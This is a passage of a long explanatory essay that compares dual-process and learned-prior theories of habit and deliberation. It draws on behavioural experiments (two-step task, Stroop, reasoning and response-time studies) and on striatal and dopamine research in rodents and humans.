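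People also tended to repeat their previous choice of ship regardless of reward (p < 5 × 10⁻¹²). A learned prior predicts this and, combined with a planner, also predicts the effect of rare flights. It doesn't directly predict the effect of reward, because winning and losing choices move the prior by the same amount. But wins and repeats can still be correlated without either causing the other, because someone who currently favours the better ship will tend both to win and to keep choosing it. This is a good reason to fit whole sequences of choices, as these researchers did, rather than only compare each trial with the next.

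The effect of mental load is harder to explain with a single prior. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Otto and colleagues in which participants had to hold two numbers in mind on some trials of the two-step task. On those trials, the influence of planning almost disappeared, while the model-free influence of reward remained strong. If load simply lowered β, reward should have lost influence and people should have defaulted to the ship they chose most often, but they instead repeated choices that had recently been rewarded.

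### Does planning increase when it pays?

The original two-step task is a poor test of whether people plan when it is worthwhile. In the example above, a difference of 0.1 between two aliens shrank to only 0.04 between the ships. The chances of winning also drift, and a single win or loss is weak evidence of what they are. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) found that simulated learners did not earn more by planning more in this task. Among 197 people, the correlation between planning and reward was 0.10, which was not significant.

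They designed a new version in which planning does earn more points. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of ships. In both pairs, one ship always goes to the first planet and the other to the second, where aliens give out varying numbers of points. A participant who does well on a planet after starting from one pair should choose the ship that goes there when the other pair appears. Participants who plan can do this at once, but those who rely on model-free learning can't, because it stores a separate value for each ship. Among 184 people, the correlation between planning and reward was 0.55.

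Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, then varied the stakes. A cue at the start of each trial told participants whether the reward would be multiplied by five. In a model that let every parameter change with the stakes, the results were as follows:

| | New task (98 people), low stakes | New task, high stakes | Original task (100 people), low stakes | Original task, high stakes |
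|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Median weight on planning** | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| **Median strength of value in choice** | 0.79 | 1.04 | 3.35 | 3.57 |

When the stakes were high, the weight on planning rose significantly in the new task (p = 0.002, *d* = 0.32) but not in the original one (p = 0.63), although the median rose there too. The increase also differed significantly between the tasks (p = 0.014). Participants in the original task had noticed the cues, since value influenced their choices more strongly when the stakes were high. So people seem to plan harder on more valuable trials only when planning can earn the extra money.

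Neither older rule predicts this as it stands. One could extend the rule of Keramati and colleagues by multiplying the VPI by the stakes, but it would then encourage planning in the original task too, because it assumes the planner has perfect information. Kool and colleagues take the results as the first evidence that people attach a cost to planning. The evidence is good but modest, because the effect is small and the tasks differ in more than whether planning increases reward. For example, flights in the new task have certain destinations, which makes its map easier to use, and people who could plan easily may have been better able to adjust their planning to the stakes.

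The results do not fit a learned prior with a fixed β well. If the model counts points before the multiplication, the fitted strength of value should have risen fivefold in both tasks, because stakes and β are interchangeable in the formula. Its median rose by only 32 per cent in one task and 7 per cent in the other. To fit even the larger increase, utility would have to grow with roughly the sixth root of the points. It is more likely that people judge a reward partly against others at the same stakes, or that β changes.

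The theory does better at explaining the difference between the tasks. When two ships differ in value by only 0.04, even a fivefold increase justifies only a small move from the prior, but there is more to gain when the values differ by whole points. A planner with a prior might also look more model-based as utility outweighs repetition. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* simulated a related model in which weakly motivated agents with strong, unhelpful habits were quick and inaccurate, while strongly motivated agents were generally both fast and accurate. But if β itself has to rise with the stakes in one task and not in another, the theory has its own arbitration problem, because something has to set β.

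### When a wrong map looks like habit

The two-step task can reveal a model-free system only if participants who plan have a correct model of the task. Suppose that a participant understands the flights but believes that some ships are lucky. After taking ship A and winning on the purple planet, the participant works out that A is worth 0.53 and B 0.57, then adds 0.05 to A for luck. This raises A to 0.58, so the participant takes it again. An experimenter would count this choice as model-free even though the participant planned it.

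Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that mistakes of this general kind could explain much of the apparent mixture. When they gave participants more detailed instructions, choices became mainly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. Their simulations also showed that purely model-based learners with an incorrect model of the task can appear to use both systems. They explain in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that they began to suspect this after story-based instructions made people behave much more like purely model-based learners.

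A story can't be the whole explanation, because Kool and colleagues also used one, and the median weight on planning in their version of the original task was still only 0.17 at low stakes. Presumably the story also has to explain why a ship sometimes goes to the wrong planet.

Castro Rodrigues et al. (2022) tested people on a two-step task before and after explaining its structure. Choices were mostly model-free at first, and planning increased sharply after the explanation. It is unclear whether people were initially learning without a model of the task or using a bad one. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) found that people's hand movements reflected the structure of a task even when their choices did not. A low weight on planning is therefore weak evidence that a person lacks a model of the task.

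Defenders of the model-free system have replied with brain data. In a California Institute of Technology thesis, Ding reports both model-free and model-based learning signals in a large sample of people who did the two-step task. If the choices alone are ambiguous, the case for a separate model-free system depends largely on such signals.

The cost-benefit rule also has trouble explaining why better instructions make people plan more in a task where planning earns little extra reward. The rule can explain this only if the instructions make planning easier, and there is some evidence that they do reduce mental effort. If so, participants found planning hard because the task was confusing, rather than because planning is inherently effortful.

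This critique strengthens the case for a single learned prior. Without the model-free influence, the data show only planning and a tendency to repeat past choices, which are the two ingredients of the learned-prior theory. The main obstacle for the theory is the effect of mental load. People under load might still be planning with a crude model of the task, such as "that ship wins", but nobody has shown this.

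### Reward learning without stored values

In 2025 the psychologist Anne Collins cast doubt on model-free learning in a simpler setting, where people learn by trial and error which key goes with each picture. Researchers usually explain this learning by values that grow with each reward. Collins reanalysed seven data sets and found that two other processes explained the choices better. One is working memory, which learns from a single outcome but holds only a few pictures and soon forgets them. The other is a slow, habit-like process that links a picture to whatever key the person pressed, whether or not the press earned a reward.

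Neither process keeps a running estimate of expected reward, but together they can look as if they do, because working memory makes most key presses correct and the habit process copies those presses. Their predictions differ from those of a value learner, which does keep such an estimate, when there are too many pictures to remember. A value learner should become less likely to press a key that has just failed, while the habit process makes the mistake more likely to recur.

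This is close to how the prior is learned in Grau-Moya and Braun's model. The habit process would be a separate prior for each picture, and working memory would supply the deliberation. Miller and colleagues doubted that habits depend on stored values. Collins's result extends that doubt to early learning, long before the behaviour would count as a habit.

Collins's model, however, takes a weighted average of two policies, whereas the free-energy formula multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on utility. Suppose habit gives key A a probability of 0.9 and memory gives key B a probability of 0.95. Averaging the two policies with equal weights gives B 53 per cent, while multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them gives B 68 per cent. If memory instead gives B a probability of 1, the average rises only to 55 per cent, but the product rises to 100 per cent. An experimenter could therefore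 tell the models apart by making people very sure of an answer that conflicts with a practised one, as long as the weights stay the same.

Collins's tasks have one step and immediate feedback. In a longer sequence, such as a lever press followed by a chain pull, a decision-maker has to credit early actions for a later reward, and stored values can help do that. Her results weaken the case for model-free learning where psychologists have most often assumed it, but they do not show that people never learn values this way.

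### Where the predictions differ

Several observations could distinguish arbitration from a single learned prior with a fixed β. Some also distinguish between the arbitration rules.

1. **Several levels of stakes.** With a fixed β and utility proportional to reward, the log-odds of the better action rise in a straight line with the stakes, in every task. Under the rule of Kool and colleagues, control shifts towards planning as the stakes pass the point where planning pays for itself, and there is no such point in a task where planning earns nothing extra. Two levels of stakes can't show the shape of this curve.

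2. **An action that is frequent but pays badly.** An experimenter could make people press one key often by instruction, while a second key, which they press less, pays more each time. If the experimenter then distracts or hurries them, stored values favour the key that pays more and a prior favours the frequent one. Since the data of Timokhov and colleagues show an effect of frequency and those of Otto and colleagues an effect of recent reward, people may well store both.

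3. **Two levers that give the same food.** Keramati and colleagues predict that a rat will go on planning however long it trains, because the levers are always equally good. Devaluing the food should then reduce pressing on both. With a learned prior, the rat has no preference between the levers but a strong tendency to press one of them. That tendency should keep it pressing after devaluation, just as it does with a single lever.

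4. **The first responses after devaluation.** In Keramati and colleagues' model, an overtrained animal at first keeps responding as quickly as before. It slows down only later, when the missing rewards have lowered its average reward and made planning worthwhile again. The rejection sampler slows down immediately. The 2005 rule predicts no change in speed, since the planner runs throughout.

5. **Doubt about the plan.** Keramati and colleagues suggest training a rat briefly to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze, then placing it directly in that arm a few times with food there only at random. The rat next starts from the opposite end, so that its usual turn leads away from the old place. On their rule the rat should still head for the old place, because the stored values that govern arbitration have not changed. The 2005 rule allows a shift towards the usual turn, because the planner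 has become less certain. A prior predicts the same shift for another reason, which is that the old place is now worth less.

6. **Thinking that confirms the default.** A driver who hears of a possible road closure may compare the routes and find that the usual one is still best. Under arbitration, this takes as long as any other planning. In the learned-prior theory, the driver has hardly moved from the prior, so the choice costs almost no information, and the sampler usually accepts the first route that comes to mind. If people are slow on such trials even when evaluating a single route is quick, they are paying to find out which action is best, and the cost of moving from a prior does not cover that.

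## Why would a mind have two processes and not a continuum?

Researchers who propose arbitration rules start from two systems and ask which should be in control. In the information-cost model, however, β can take any value from zero upwards. In the example where the right action has a prior probability of 0.1, the probability of choosing it rises smoothly towards 1 as β grows. Choices look like habit at low β and like careful thought at high β, but there is no value at which one process takes over from another. If people do have two processes, something outside the model must explain why, and two research groups have tried to identify it.

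### A short description of one's own behaviour

*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) begins with the problem of learning new tasks quickly. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model of some data is the one that takes the fewest total bits to state the model and correct its mistakes. For example, describing a driver's route as "always turn left" with two exceptions might take fewer bits than listing every turn.

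Moskovitz and colleagues apply the principle to an agent's own behaviour. The default policy is the short rule, and a second policy, the control policy, supplies the exceptions. With p for the control policy and p₀ for the default, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,D(p\,\|\,p_0)-\gamma\,C(p_0)$$

where R is reward, C(p₀) is the complexity of the default, and γ is the weight on that complexity. The first two terms are those of the information-cost model, and the researchers usually use the equivalent of β = 10. The third term is new. Without it, a default that responds to the situation could copy the control policy exactly, and deliberation would have nothing left to do. The same difficulty arises in the information-cost model if every situation gets its own prior for free.

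The agent has two neural networks of the same size, which receive the same inputs. The control network chooses the actions and learns from reward, minus the penalty for departing from the default. The default network learns by copying the control network's action probabilities. Random noise multiplies the strength of each of the default network's connections, and the complexity term pushes the noise up. A noisy connection carries little information, so the default network ends up with reliable connections only where they improve its copying enough to justify their complexity.

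The Stroop task shows what the default learns. People see the name of a colour printed in some colour, and must either read the word or name the ink colour. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), the preprint of the paper, describes the simulation of this task in full. On 80 per cent of the trials, the agent had to read the word. The default network learned to respond with the word and ignore both the ink and the instruction, a simple rule that is correct on 90 per cent of the trials. The control network departed furthest from the default when the agent had to name the ink colour and the word named a different colour. The agent was also slowest on these trials, as people are.

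In other simulations of control, an agent that went to one goal nine times as often as another acquired a default that always headed for the more frequent goal. Given a choice between two sets of Stroop trials, the agent preferred the set with fewer conflicts, as people do. These results help with the problem of defining the context a habit belongs to when habit is modeled as a learned prior. The modeler doesn't have to decide in advance that the default may respond to the word but not to the instruction, because the agent learns which inputs are worth including.

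The simulations of reward learning are less convincing. The agent tended to repeat past choices, as rats do, and the longer it had trained, the longer it kept pressing a lever that no longer gave a reward. But most attempts to find such an effect of training in people have failed. In a version of the two-step task, the control policy looked model-based and the default model-free, but only under what Moskovitz and colleagues call "carefully-chosen" settings. Most of the 54 combinations they tried produced mixtures of the two patterns, and either policy could show either one. The clean division that dual-process theorists describe needed a complexity weight of 100, whereas the total description length was shortest at a weight of 1.

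To test judgement, the researchers had the agent compare two options on four features. At the usual settings it relied mainly on one feature, a shortcut that people also use. When the researchers cut the penalty for departing from the default to a tenth of its usual value, the control policy weighed the features more evenly, while the default kept the shortcut. A default that responds to only some of its inputs can produce this reliance on one feature, but a single prior over actions can't, as the experiment on sorting panels of symbols showed.

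All of these are matches between patterns, not fits to anyone's data. The agent has two networks because its designers chose that number. They explain why a simple policy helps alongside a complex one. In a grid of four rooms, the agent found the shortest paths to new goals in fewer attempts than an agent without the complexity term. An agent with only a control network also made more mistakes than the full agent on a type of Stroop trial that neither had trained on. The researchers mention that more levels would be possible, but they did not build an agent with three or more networks.

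In the trained agent, the control network's output replaces the default's at every step, so the default affects behaviour only through the penalty during training. If the agent were hurried, it would act on whatever the control network had worked out so far, not on its default. The researchers had to remove the control network to observe default behaviour. People who take the old turn when distracted, by contrast, presumably still have their equivalent of the control network.

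### When choosing how to think takes time

In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) ask why a mind would have two systems rather than one or 93. Having more systems lets a person better match the amount of thought to the situation, but choosing among them takes more time and effort. The best number therefore depends on how much the environment varies and how hard it is to tell which system suits a situation. They found that, under a plausible range of conditions, it is best to have one fast system that doesn't deliberate and one slow system that deliberates and is more accurate on average.

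A much simpler calculation shows why the best number of levels of thought can be so small. Suppose the ideal amount of thought varies across situations, spread evenly over some range, and a person has a fixed set of evenly spaced levels to choose from. The loss from thinking too much or too little grows with the square of the error, so if using one level for everything loses 1 unit on average, n levels lose 1/n². Suppose also that each level beyond the first adds a fixed loss to every decision, because the person has to work out which level to use.

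| Number of levels | Loss from the wrong amount of thought | Total if each extra level costs 0.3 | Total if each extra level costs 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | **0.55** (best) | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.71 | **0.23** (best) |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

The second level removes three quarters of the loss, and the third removes only another 14 per cent of the original loss. Two levels are therefore best over a wide range of costs, from about 0.14 to 0.75. If situations varied over half the range, every loss would be a quarter as large, and a single level would be best at a cost of 0.3. If choosing had no cost, a continuum would be best. Both levels in this example involve some deliberation because situations that need none are rare. A level with no deliberation would be best if many familiar situations needed none and the rest needed a lot.

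Some evidence suggests that the effort of choosing affects how people choose. In *Dual-Routes and the Cost of Determining Least-Costs*, Phillips, Takeda and Sugimoto (2017) let people find a target through either of two visual searches, one of which could be easier. Participants compared the two only under some conditions, and the effort of working out which was easier affected which one they used.

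The argument is a good reason to expect a few levels of thought instead of a continuum, but it doesn't require the levels to differ in kind. A person with one process and two settings, β = 0 for familiar situations and β = 5 for the rest, would have a fast system without deliberation and a slower, more accurate one. The learned-prior theory needs only to let β jump between values to incorporate this result.

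### Do the features go together?

Many psychologists think the two systems differ in more than speed. They usually describe one kind of process as intentional, controllable, conscious and demanding, and the other as none of these. Melnikoff and Bargh argued in 2018 that the features don't go together in this way. If each feature is either present or absent, four features allow 16 combinations, and a mind with these two types of process should show only two of them.

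Melnikoff and Bargh's best example is the first answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, ten cents, which is intentional but not controllable. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* reports that no experimenter has found a way to make people's first answer 8 or 13 cents instead. Melnikoff and Bargh see the same combination in many of the biases that made the two-system account famous.

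Pennycook (2018) and four other defenders of the distinction, including De Neys, Evans and Stanovich, replied that current theorists had already rejected the version being criticized. Evans and Stanovich had answered a similar criticism five years earlier. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer had listed six contrasts between the two types, which make 64 combinations, and argued that only two of these should occur. Evans and Stanovich doubted that any theory in psychology could meet that standard. They argued that one defining difference, the use of working memory, is enough, and that the other features need not go with it.

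This reply preserves the distinction but makes it less useful. If a fast response can be deliberate and a biased one can come from careful thought, then researchers can infer little about a process's other features from the fact that it is intuitive. Sherman and Klein (2023) conclude that researchers must test which features each process has. The correlation between the features also needs an explanation, which Bellini-Leite (2022), in *Dual Process Theory*, calls the unity problem. The description-length model partly explains the correlation. A simple default ignores much of the context, suits frequent situations better than rare ones, and is associated with quick responses when the control policy agrees with it. But the model doesn't explain why the default would be unconscious or unintended.

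### What a fast response shows

Many researchers have taken a quick choice as evidence that the person chose by intuition. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, object that people also choose slowly when they like two options about equally. Suppose an experimenter offers good ales and poor bourbons. Most people will strongly prefer the ale and choose it quickly, while the few who choose bourbon will tend to like the two about equally and so choose slowly. An experimenter who offered poor ales and good bourbons would find the reverse, so neither would have learned which drink people favour by intuition.

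In one experiment, 25 people made 70 choices between keeping more money and giving more to someone else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. But people chose selfishly 64 per cent of the time, and those who did so most often had the largest difference in speed. Once the researchers controlled for how strongly each person preferred the chosen option, the difference disappeared. But they estimated these preferences from the same choices, so the estimates could have included an intuitive pull towards selfishness, which controlling for preference would then hide.

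Another of their experiments avoids this problem by changing the payoffs. Groups of four received money that each member could keep or put into a common pot. Each unit in the pot paid every member 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, and 175 people made one decision at each rate.

| Return to each member | Average contribution | Contribution by the faster half | Contribution by the slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
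| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% (difference not significant) |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

If people were generous by intuition and selfish only on reflection, the faster half should have given more at every rate. Instead, people gave slowly when giving was expensive and quickly when it was cheap. This shows that the speed of a choice is poor evidence of the process behind it. Krajbich and colleagues point out that the result doesn't rule out a bias towards generosity or contradict the findings of time-pressure experiments.

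The result is also hard to reconcile with the information-cost model. When two options are equally good, a decision-maker gains nothing by departing from the prior, so the relative entropy is zero and the rejection sampler accepts the first option it draws. With an even prior and β = 2, the sampler needs one draw if the options are equal and 1.8 on average if one is better by 1. People, however, take longer to choose when the options are equal.

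Lai and Gershman's equation for response time adds a term for uncertainty over actions. It could fit the data, but only if the uncertainty term has a larger weight than the information term. With an even prior, uncertainty falls by as many bits as information rises, so if the weights were equal, the similarity of the options would not affect the predicted response time. The drift-diffusion model predicts slow choices between similar options without needing unequal weights, because a small difference in value gives a low drift rate.

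Response times are more informative when experimenters change the intuitive answer and keep the rest of the problem the same. In *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016) rewrote puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem so that the tempting answer was correct, or so that there was no tempting answer. People were faster when the tempting answer was correct and slower when there was none, as dual-process theorists predict. The theory of learned priors predicts this too, because people need little deliberation when their prior already favours the right answer.

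People who take longer are also not much more likely to be right. *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy among 391 people who attempted three such puzzles.

### Logic, belief and time pressure

Evans and Stanovich base their case on experiments that interfere with deliberation. In one task, people judge whether a believable or unbelievable conclusion follows from two premises. In three early experiments, people accepted 89 per cent of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56 per cent of valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71 and 10 per cent. On average, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability by 47.

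When later experimenters hurried people or gave them something to remember during the task, the effect of logic on their answers shrank and the effect of belief grew. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these conditions merely made the task harder, people would have guessed more, and both effects could have shrunk. They take the changes in opposite directions as evidence of two types of processing.

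One process with a learned prior predicts the same movements. Suppose that a believable conclusion gives "valid" a prior probability of 0.8, an unbelievable one gives it 0.2, and the correct answer is better by 1. At β = 3, validity raises acceptance by 82 percentage points and believability raises it by 15. At β = 1, validity raises it by 32 and believability by 51. Lowering β alone therefore weakens the effect of validity and strengthens that of believability, and at β = 1 the effects happen to be close to those in the early experiments. The evidence therefore counts against a single process only if it lacks a prior, as softmax with fixed values does. However, the prior must depend on the content of the conclusion, and something must evaluate that content quickly.

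Evans and Stanovich also distinguish types of thinking from modes. People can reason with any degree of care, but the two researchers treat this as a difference in mode, within deliberate thinking. How often deliberation overrides an intuition can also vary smoothly, and the average answer from a mixture of two processes changes smoothly with their proportions. A smooth change in people's average answers is therefore no evidence against two types.

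Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested directly whether people switch processes. They had 128 people choose between two stocks on the advice of four experts whose past accuracy was shown on the screen. One group was told to decide intuitively and quickly, the other to reflect and take their time. The reflective group took 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 for the intuitive group, and made the statistically better choice 91 per cent of the time, compared with 87.

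The mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups. If deliberation were a different process, more people in the reflective group should have followed step-by-step rules, such as trusting the most accurate expert who favours one stock. A network model, in which experts and options strengthen or weaken one another until one option wins, fitted 59 per cent of all participants best. It predicted response times slightly better in the reflective group, although the average correlations were low in both groups (0.29 in the reflective group and 0.23 in the other).

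*Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* similarly reports that people with low and high scores on bat-and-ball puzzles differed in degree, not in kind.

This is good evidence that asking people to reflect does not change how they combine advice they can already see. It is weaker evidence about intuition, since 5.6 seconds is plenty of time to deliberate. Evans and Stanovich could say that both groups used deliberate thinking in different modes, and Forst and Glöckner accept that other tasks might involve a different process.

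### Knowing when to think

A person with two processes, or with two settings of one, has to know when to switch. De Neys argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* that the usual theories make this impossible. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble from either a tray with 1 red marble in 10 or a tray with 9 in 100. The small tray gives the better chance, but many people prefer the large one because it holds more red marbles. According to these theories, intuition produces only the wrong answer, and the right one requires deliberation. Someone who has not yet deliberated would then have no sign that the intuitive answer is wrong, and so no reason to start deliberating.

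De Neys proposes that intuition can produce both answers, with different strengths. When the strengths are close, the person is uncertain. Deliberation starts once the uncertainty passes a threshold and stops when it has fallen again. His evidence includes experiments in which people answer a problem very quickly, then have plenty of time to reconsider and answer again. If the right answer required deliberation, it should appear only in the second answer, but some people give it in the first. De Neys also cites a review by the psychologist David Rand in which limiting deliberation raised generous choices by only 3.1 per cent on average.

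The proposal carries over easily to a learned prior. β would rise when the prior is even, which indicates uncertainty, and stay low when the prior is strong. That would explain why the driver with a 95 per cent prior takes the old turn without thinking, but not why the same driver ever stops to think at that junction. Some sign that the usual action has become bad must also be able to raise β. Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, also object to using uncertainty as the switch.

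De Neys says that his argument holds whether intuition and deliberation differ in degree or in kind, and that experiments cannot settle how many processes there are. *Reframing Single- and Dual-Process Theories as Cognitive Models* (2021) replies that this is true only while theorists argue about defining properties. Once each side states its theory as a model of how people process information, the theories can make different predictions.

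### Telling two processes from one

Responses on a continuous scale would help distinguish two processes from one graded process. Suppose people have practised reaching straight ahead, but the best direction is now 40 degrees to the right, and the payoff falls with the square of the distance from it. With one graded process and a bell-shaped prior, reaches form a single cluster at each β, and the cluster moves from 0 towards 40 degrees as β rises, passing through 20. With two processes that take turns, reaches form two clusters, near 0 and near 40 degrees, and extra time changes only how many fall in each. The payoff has to fall gradually because, if only the exact direction were rewarded, moving part of the way would earn nothing and a single process could also produce two clusters.

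Two clusters would show that people switch, but they might be switching between two values of β. To show a difference in kind, experimenters would need evidence that the processes use different information. They could look for it in the reasoning task. With fixed priors, each β gives one pair of effects, such as 82 points for logic and 15 for belief, or 32 and 51, so time pressure and memory load should move people along the same curve. If memory load cut the effect of logic to 32 points but left the effect of belief at 15, no value of β could produce that result. Something else must have changed, and measuring the prior separately would show whether it had.

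The default in the description-length model completely ignores the instruction in the Stroop task, which makes another test possible. An experimenter could vary the reward for following the instruction and look only at quick responses from people who had time to read it. The reward should have no effect on these responses if a separate default produces them, but a small effect that grows steadily with time if there is one graded process. If the reward had no effect and the same people also showed two separate clusters, the results would be hard to explain with a single process and a smoothly varying β.

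## What does the brain evidence show?

If the learned-prior theory describes brains as well as behaviour, the brain must store how likely each action is in each situation, and repeating an action must strengthen its stored tendency whether or not a reward follows. Some brain activity must also increase with the distance between the stored tendency and the policy that deliberation reaches. Most of the evidence on how these tendencies are stored and strengthened comes from the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives signals from much of the cortex and helps select actions.

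### Damage to the striatum

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, damaged the dorsolateral (upper and outer) part of the striatum in some rats and gave others a sham operation. They trained both groups to press a lever for sugar on an interval schedule, which tends to produce habits. They then made the sugar unpleasant by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. Both groups ate less sugar afterwards, by a similar amount. But when the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting sugar, those with dorsolateral damage pressed less, while the sham-operated rats kept pressing. In a second experiment, rats with damage to the dorsomedial (upper and inner) part also kept pressing, so the result depends on where the damage is.

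*Selective lesions of the dorsomedial striatum impair serial spatial reversal learning* reports a different problem in rats with dorsomedial damage. They adapted poorly when the correct side kept switching, although they had caught up by the last switch. Rats with dorsolateral damage adapted normally.

Yin and colleagues concluded that goal-directed control takes over when the habit system fails. The learned-prior theory predicts the same behaviour if the dorsolateral striatum holds the prior. In the earlier lever example at β = 2, a rat with a prior of 0.99 on pressing keeps pressing 93 per cent of the time after devaluation. A rat without the stored prior would start from even odds and press 12 per cent of the time. While the food was still good, losing the prior would only reduce pressing from nearly always to 88 per cent of the time.

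The rats had surgery before training, so the experiment can't show whether the region stores the tendency or is only needed to learn it. It also doesn't show how the two regions work together. *Differential Dynamics of Activity Changes in Dorsolateral and Dorsomedial Striatal Loops* describes recordings from both regions while rats learned to navigate a T-shaped maze. Activity patterns developed in both regions at once, but with very different time courses. This fits a prior that builds up alongside the evaluation of actions better than it fits a habit system that starts learning once planning has finished. But the researchers proposed that the dorsomedial region regulates how much the dorsolateral region influences action, which is closer to arbitration.

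### The human putamen

The human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum is the posterior putamen. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) scanned 199 people, 55 of whom had a psychiatric diagnosis. Participants swiped a trackball left or right to collect gold or silver coins, in 20 blocks of about a minute or less. The researchers then devalued one kind of coin by announcing that its piggy bank was full. Participants swiped for a final 90 seconds without feedback, and the researchers measured the share of swipes for the coin that still had value. These shares clustered near 100 per cent and near 50 per cent, and the researchers classified people below about 65 per cent as habitual.

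They then adjusted for differences in how fast people swiped and built a statistical classifier to tell the two groups apart from brain activity during training, before the devaluation. Among 108 healthy participants, the classifier identified the right group 63 per cent of the time using activity in a small part of the left posterior putamen, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. No other region gave a reliable result, including the prefrontal areas that researchers usually associate with planning.

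The classifier also worked on people it had not been trained on. Given one habitual and one goal-directed person, it would rank them correctly about 67 per cent of the time among 36 other healthy participants (p = 0.044) and 74 per cent among the patients (p = 0.001). Chance alone would be unlikely to produce these results, but Johri and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy is modest.

It is less clear that the classifier picked up a stronger prior. Participants had practised both swipes, for coins of equal value, so a learned prior should have favoured neither swipe in the final test. With an even prior, a share of 50 per cent means that value had no influence on the choice. The theory treats this as a sign of low β, not as a measure of how strong a person's habits are. Not knowing which swipe earned which coin would have the same effect, and people who did know were more often goal-directed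 (p = 0.003). A better test of learned priors would have people practise one swipe far more than the other and then devalue its coin. The researchers also did not compare short with long training, as Tricomi and colleagues had done in their overtraining experiment.

The two clusters don't require two kinds of process either. Suppose β is spread evenly across people on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and the good coin is better by 1. About 30 per cent of people would choose the good coin less than 60 per cent of the time, and 33 per cent would choose it more than 90 per cent of the time. Only 37 per cent would fall in the much wider range between.

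### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

With a separate prior for each situation, the running-average rule for updating the prior can be written as

$$p_0(a|s)\;\leftarrow\;p_0(a|s)+\lambda\,\big[x(a)-p_0(a|s)\big]$$

where x(a) is 1 for the action taken and 0 for every other action. The term in brackets is the *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly its past behaviour predicted it. The term has the same form as the reward prediction error that many dopamine neurons signal, but it contains no reward. Grau-Moya and Braun's learning rule uses the same quantity.

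In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in mice. A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port, where it heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones. The pitch indicated whether to go to the left or the right port for water. The researchers used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the tail of the striatum (the rear part) and the ventral striatum (the lower front part).

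Dopamine in the ventral striatum rose when the mouse got water and dipped when it did not. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine barely responded to water but rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It rose just as much during these movements when the researchers left out the sound.

The dopamine signal in the tail shrank over training (nine mice, *d* = 1.2), as an action prediction error should when the mouse's response to a sound becomes more predictable. A signal that only accompanies movement should change only if the movement does, and changes in speed and turning angle explained little of the decline. The signal was also smaller when the mouse had made the same response to the same sound the time before. It grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the mouse made a familiar movement in an unfamiliar situation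 (six mice, *d* = 1.8). Giving the mouse more or less water than it expected did not significantly change the signal.

These results match the prediction well, but a statistical model of the sound, the movement and the outcome explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in the tail's dopamine over a whole session, compared with 31 per cent in the ventral striatum.

### Does the signal train the mouse?

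To test whether the signal causes learning, Greenstreet and colleagues removed it in some mice and increased it in others. They increased it by shining light on dopamine fibres they had genetically altered to respond to light.

| Manipulation | Mice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the tail before training | 11, with 10 controls | Slower learning (*d* = 2.0) and a lower peak performance (*d* = 1.7) |
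| Destroying only the dopamine neurons that supply the tail | 9, with 5 controls | Slower learning (*d* = 1.7) and a lower peak performance (*d* = 2.4) |
| Extra dopamine in the tail at the moment of choice | 7 | A growing bias towards the reinforced side (*d* = 2.1) |
| Extra dopamine in the tail when the outcome arrived | 6 | No significant bias |

The effects are large, but the groups are too small to estimate their size precisely. The extra dopamine did not change the choice on the trial when the mouse received it. Instead, the bias built up over the session, as expected if dopamine trains a tendency rather than triggering a movement. The natural dopamine signal had a similar effect. After a larger signal, four mice were more likely to repeat the choice, and in a separate analysis of six mice, the next path to the port was more like the previous one.

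The damaged mice also fell behind at the point the theory predicts. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), the group's leader, Marcus Stephenson-Jones, says that mice with and without damage learned alike until they chose correctly about 60 to 70 per cent of the time. A prior that copies past choices can't help until those choices start to favour the correct port. If a mouse knows that the correct port is better by 1 and has β = 2, a permanently even prior would hold its accuracy at 88 per cent. If it instead learned a separate prior for each sound by copying its own choices, its accuracy would rise towards 100 per cent.

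Greenstreet and colleagues found the same division of labour in a computer model. A learner trained only by action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its initial guesses. A learner trained by both these errors and reward was faster than one trained by reward alone.

### One prior or one for each sound?

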